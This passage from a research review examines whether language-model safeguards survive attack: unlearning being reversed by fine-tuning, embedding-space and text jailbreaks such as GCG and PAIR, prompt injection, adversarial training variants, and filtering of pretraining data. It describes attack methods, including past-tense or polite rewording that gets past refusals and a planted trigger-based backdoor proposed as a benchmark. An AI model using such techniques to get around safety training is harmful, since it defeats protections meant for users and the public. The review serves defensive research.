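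They report that fine-tuning could undo the best unlearning methods within 16 steps, although their appendix lists some runs of up to 50 steps. The shortest run, a single step on 64 examples, raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. Those examples came from biology papers without hazardous content, so that step is unlikely to have taught the models the missing material, which was almost certainly still in the weights.

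Across the 65 models, the embedding-space attack's success correlated with that of text attacks, which gives auditors a reason to use it even for models that accept only text. The evidence is limited, because all the models descend from Llama 3 8B and 64 of them are snapshots from only eight training runs. Che and colleagues found no clear correlation in a similar comparison of nine models, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests and one to comply with them.

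Universal attacks may not fully solve the problem of injected knowledge. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports a text prefix, optimised on seven WMDP-Bio questions, that raised a base model's accuracy on the full test from 39.9% to 53.8%. The researchers take this as a sign that the prefix injected knowledge. However, seven questions can hardly contain the answers to all the others, so the prefix may have helped the model use what it already knew or handle the format better. Either way, higher accuracy after an attack doesn't prove that the attack reversed unlearning.

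Attacks on a model that has not gone through unlearning give some idea of how large this effect is. In Che and colleagues' tests, the best text attack added five points to the original Llama 3's score, and the best tampering attack added one. The same kinds of tampering added more than 30 points to the scores of seven of the eight unlearned models. A general boost to test performance is unlikely to explain such a large difference, even allowing for the original model having less room to improve.

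### Tests of newer unlearning methods

Before these disputes, Jakub Łucki and colleagues had shown in 2024 that fine-tuning a model on data unrelated to the unlearned material could restore it. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports a partly different result for two newer methods that redirect a model's internal representations. Fine-tuning on a small number of biology or cybersecurity samples fully restored the forgotten knowledge, but fine-tuning on unrelated text did not. Decoding the intermediate layers also failed to recover the knowledge under one of the two methods, while fine-tuning and pruning, which removes some of the model's weights, still worked. An auditor who relied on layer decoding alone could therefore wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

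Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey that concentrates on gradient-based methods. They distinguish three outcomes: the model only stops expressing a fact, its internal traces of the fact weaken, or it matches a model retrained without the data. They conclude that no family of methods they reviewed achieves the third. They also find that the common benchmarks, including TOFU and WMDP, can't certify that knowledge is gone when an attacker uses embedding-space attacks or retraining.

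Gupta and colleagues found that even typed prompts could work well against four recent unlearning methods on TOFU. One method, SimNPO, scored 0.999 out of 1 on a standard measure of how closely an unlearned model resembles one that never trained on the forgotten data. The researchers had another language model write and revise prompts for 40 questions about two forgotten authors. These prompts succeeded 72.8% to 84.3% of the time, depending on the method, compared with 87.5% for the model without unlearning.

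Those rates probably overstate how much knowledge the models retained. A judge model scored each response for leaked information, and any score above 0.2 counted as a success. Its verdict matched a human's in only seven of ten sampled cases, and in two of the other three it accepted plausible but wrong answers. The researchers' main example of a leak is the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which a model never trained on TOFU might get right from the surname alone. They report no attack on such a model, so their results can't distinguish lucky guesses from retained knowledge.

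## Has anything since made models resist such attacks?

Newer training methods have made models much harder to break with typed prompts, but embedding-space attacks with no size limit still break them. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data protects better against tampering, but requires training a new model from scratch.

### Using the attack for training

Adversarial training attacks a model during training and adjusts its weights so that the attack stops working. The method comes from image recognition, where researchers write it as a min-max problem:

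minimise over θ: average of [ maximum over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of L(F(e + δ), s) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, e for an input, s for the correct output and δ for a perturbation no longer than ε. The inner step finds the most damaging perturbation within that limit, and the outer step changes the weights to reduce the damage.

In adversarial training for language models, the inner step used to be a search for adversarial text. R2D2, published with HarmBench (Mazeika et al., 2024), ran the discrete attack GCG throughout training. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux et al., 2024) used an embedding-space attack instead. Four of its five authors also wrote "Soft Prompt Threats".

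Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), adds a perturbation to the request's own embeddings instead of appending new vectors. It also limits the size of the perturbation. For the models with 7 billion parameters, the limit was 5% to 7.5% of the average length of a token's embedding. Given a harmful request e and a harmful reply h, the inner step takes ten gradient steps towards

δ* = the δ within the limit that makes log p(h | e + δ) largest

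The outer step then solves

minimise over θ: average of [ −log p(s | e + δ*) + log p(h | e + δ*) ] − average of log p(u | q)

where s is now a fixed refusal, and u is a good answer to an ordinary request q. The first term falls as the refusal becomes more likely, and the second falls as the harmful reply becomes less likely. The last term preserves the model's ordinary behaviour.

Suppose that under attack the model gives the refusal a probability of 0.05 and the harmful reply 0.60. The part in square brackets is then 3.0 − 0.5, or about 2.5. If training moves the probabilities to 0.90 and 0.01, that value drops to about −4.5. It could keep falling without limit as the harmful reply's probability approached zero, so the researchers capped both terms. Without the caps, models tended to stop answering harmless requests.

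A second version, CAPO, needs no ordinary requests. It compares the perturbed model's preference for the refusal with the original model's, which helps limit how far the new model drifts from the original.

R2D2 takes 2,570 passes through the model to compute one adversarial example, while CAT and CAPO each take 20 because they follow the gradient instead of trying out token swaps. Over a full training run, CAPO used about 299 times fewer passes than R2D2, and CAT about 708 times fewer.

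### Results against text attacks

Xhonneux and colleagues trained five models and tested each on 40 HarmBench requests. The table gives success rates before and after CAT.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 70% → 5% | 12.5% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 25% → 5% | 12.5% → 2.5% | 40% → 40% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 65% → 0% | 90% → 77.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | 75% → 5% | 60% → 0% | 87.5% → 10% |
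| Llama 2 7B | 42.5% → 5% | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points, so the small differences mean little, but the drops under GCG are large. The perturbations seem to have caused these drops. GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points when the researchers fine-tuned Gemma with CAPO's type of loss but no perturbations, compared with 62.5 points when they included a single perturbation step.

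PAIR, which uses a second language model to rewrite the request, still worked well against Phi-3-Mini and Mistral. CAPO did better on Phi-3-Mini, where all three attacks failed on every request.

The researchers also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the embedding-space attack and its loss under GCG. They suggest that the embedding-space attack, which takes less compute, could stand in for GCG. But their p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four models.

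The training made the models less useful. Zephyr's score on MT-Bench, a chat test marked out of 10, fell from 7.28 to 5.51. Phi-3-Mini answered 97.5% of 40 harmless requests before CAT and 65% afterwards. A Zephyr model trained with R2D2 answered only 42.5% of them.

Part of the problem was that most harmful requests in the training data were worded as commands. The R2D2 model refused the command "Tell me a story" but complied with a polite version, and it also complied with harmful requests when they were worded politely.

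### Later versions of the method

It isn't obvious why training on perturbed vectors should help against text. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, studied this in a much simpler model, a linear transformer that solves regression problems from examples in its prompt. They proved an upper bound on its error under attack, which has roughly this form:

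error ≤ C · (1 + Mρ²/N²) · (σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + C′

The prompt has N examples, and the attacker can move M of them by up to ρ. C and C′ are constants, and ε is the maximum size of perturbations during training. The σ values are the singular values of the model's embedding matrix, which measure how much the matrix stretches inputs in different directions.

A larger ε lowers the bound if the other quantities stay fixed, and this is how Fu and Wang explain why the training works. But a lower upper bound doesn't guarantee a lower error, and real language models are far more complicated. The bound also grows without limit as ρ grows, so it gives no assurance against an unlimited attack.

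The formula suggests that very large and very small singular values are both bad for robustness. Fu and Wang therefore added a penalty on the variance of these values and called the result ER-CAT. They tested it on six models with six text attacks:

- On Llama 2, GCG succeeded 41.0% of the time before training, 23.6% after CAT and 15.6% after ER-CAT.
- On Vicuna, ER-CAT was slightly less robust to GCG than CAT (16.4% against 12.6%) but much more useful. A judge preferred its answers to a reference model's 65.1% of the time, compared with 36.7% for CAT.
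- On Llama 3.1, ER-CAT was less useful than CAT, with a preference rate of 29.7% against 45.7%.

The new penalty may not explain these differences. Fu and Wang weighted the safety part of the loss at 0.1 in ER-CAT and 0.5 in CAT, and the lower weight alone could make a model more useful and less robust. In tests on two models, they also found that changing the strength of the penalty had little effect.

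Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, kept the attack but changed how training combines the results. CAT averages the loss over all adversarial examples, so a few serious failures can get lost among many successes. Their method, WARDEN, replaces the average with

T · log( average of exp(loss / T) )

where a smaller T gives more weight to the worst examples. With two examples whose losses are 1 and 3, the harder one gets 88% of the weight at T = 1 but only 55% at T = 10. WARDEN adjusts T during training.

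On Mistral, WARDEN cut the average success rate of four types of harmful prompt from 44.1% to 20.6% when added to CAPO, and from 10.0% to 5.6% when added to CAT. Some models became too cautious. One version of Llama 3 resisted every attack but answered only 65% of harmless requests, compared with 100% for ordinary CAT. Zhang and colleagues warn that giving hard examples extra weight does not guarantee protection against very different attacks.

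### A negative result on prompt injection

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) had less success with embedding-space training in *SecPO*. They wanted to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and an existing defence that trains on fixed text attacks. That defence cut the success rate of similar attacks from 98.1% to 1.8%.

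The researchers then inserted ten trainable vectors into each injected instruction, trying three positions and either five or ten optimisation steps. All six versions were less secure than the text-trained model, with attack success rates between 2.2% and 7.0%. Ten steps gave better security than five but greatly reduced general capability. The most secure version they discuss scored 25.9% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 46.7% for the text-trained model.

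This result doesn't directly contradict the earlier findings, because it covers only one model and one task, and the vectors went into injected instructions rather than harmful requests. The baseline is also weaker than 1.8% suggests, since attacks that adapted to the text-trained model succeeded 85% to 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues compare the six versions only on fixed attacks, so the comparison doesn't show how they would perform against adaptive ones.

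Training on stronger text attacks did work. A language model made up to 240 attempts to find a good injection for each training example. Together with a new loss function, this cut the success rate of adaptive attacks to between 7% and 12%. Training took 18 hours on 16 high-end GPUs, which is now within reach of a well-funded research group. That weakens the argument for using embedding-space training to save compute.

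### What happens without a size limit

All of these success rates are for text attacks, and CAT and its successors train models against small perturbations. The attack in "Soft Prompt Threats" has no size limit, so resistance to GCG or PAIR is weak evidence that a model would resist it.

Xhonneux and colleagues' trained models resisted better than the originals when the attack stayed within the limit used in training. The researchers also tested an unlimited attack in an appendix. It pushed the loss to almost zero on every model, well below the level at which the models would begin an agreeing reply to every harmful request.

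The test measured only the agreeing opening, and no judge scored the answers that would have followed. An unlimited perturbation could turn the embeddings of a harmful request into those of a harmless one, which a useful model should agree to, so some failures on this measure are unavoidable. Still, the result gives no reason to think that CAT would stop the 2024 attack.

In Che and colleagues' unlearning tests, adversarial training also failed to stop tampering from restoring knowledge. Ordinary releases are still vulnerable too. In *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) obtained harmful responses from all six open-weight models they tested.

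### Models that never learned the material

If an attacker can always make a model comply, one remaining defence is to ensure that the model lacks dangerous knowledge. Unlearning tries to remove that knowledge after training, but fine-tuning can usually restore it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) instead filtered dangerous material out of the training data before training began.

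The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. A first filter flagged any document with at least two terms from a list drawn from biology papers, which came to about 8% of the main training documents. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded every flagged document. They also made a less strict version for the last stage of training, in which a small classifier checked the flagged documents and restored some of them. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

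The filtered models had much less knowledge of the target topics but no measurable loss of other abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times what earlier defences could withstand.

Fine-tuning is a different test from an embedding-space attack, but there is good reason to expect filtering to help against both, because attack vectors can draw out a fact only if the model has learned it or can work it out. Answer-forcing doesn't get around this, because the attacker must already have the answer. A filtered model might agree to a dangerous request but be unable to answer it correctly.

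The protection has several gaps:

- **Information in the prompt.** The filtered models could use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Circuit breakers helped with this, but no defence in the study withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information.
- **More fine-tuning.** The 300 million tokens amount to about 0.05% of the text used to train the model. An attacker with more data and computing power might still teach it the missing material.
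- **More capable models.** The researchers did not try to match the best models of this size. A much stronger model might be able to work out some of the missing facts from the rest of its knowledge.
- **Other kinds of harm.** Filtering suits specialist knowledge that appears in recognisable documents. It would probably do less against harassment or scams, which need little specialist knowledge.

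Filtering also can't repair a model that is already public.

### Should a defence have to survive an unlimited attack?

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) argues that unlimited attacks are "more suitable as sanity checks than realistic threat models". In image recognition, an attacker with no limit can replace one picture with another, so if a defence appears to survive, the test is probably faulty. Text attacks on language models can't serve as this kind of check, because they often fail without a lot of human effort, even when the attacker can write anything.

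Embedding-space attacks can help test whether a defense merely hides the gradients that an attacker needs. The success of the unlimited attack on CAT is reassuring in one way, because it suggests that the training did not merely hide these gradients. This makes the models' resistance to text attacks more believable.

The position paper describes attacks on a model's internal representations as mainly a development tool, because they require access to the weights. That reason is weak for open-weight models, since every user has that access.

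Schwinn and colleagues also want researchers to work on goals that are easier to measure. For example, researchers could test whether an attack can make a model use a particular slur, which a program can detect without a judge model. They could also train a model to reveal a secret key only when it receives a hidden trigger. They would then know that a successful attack exists, so they could conclude that any attack that failed was too weak. Schwinn and colleagues promised to revisit their arguments a year or more after publication.

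They acknowledge that simple tests could miss real weaknesses. People found that putting a harmful request in the past tense or asking politely got past the refusals of most leading models, and automatic attacks had revealed neither trick.
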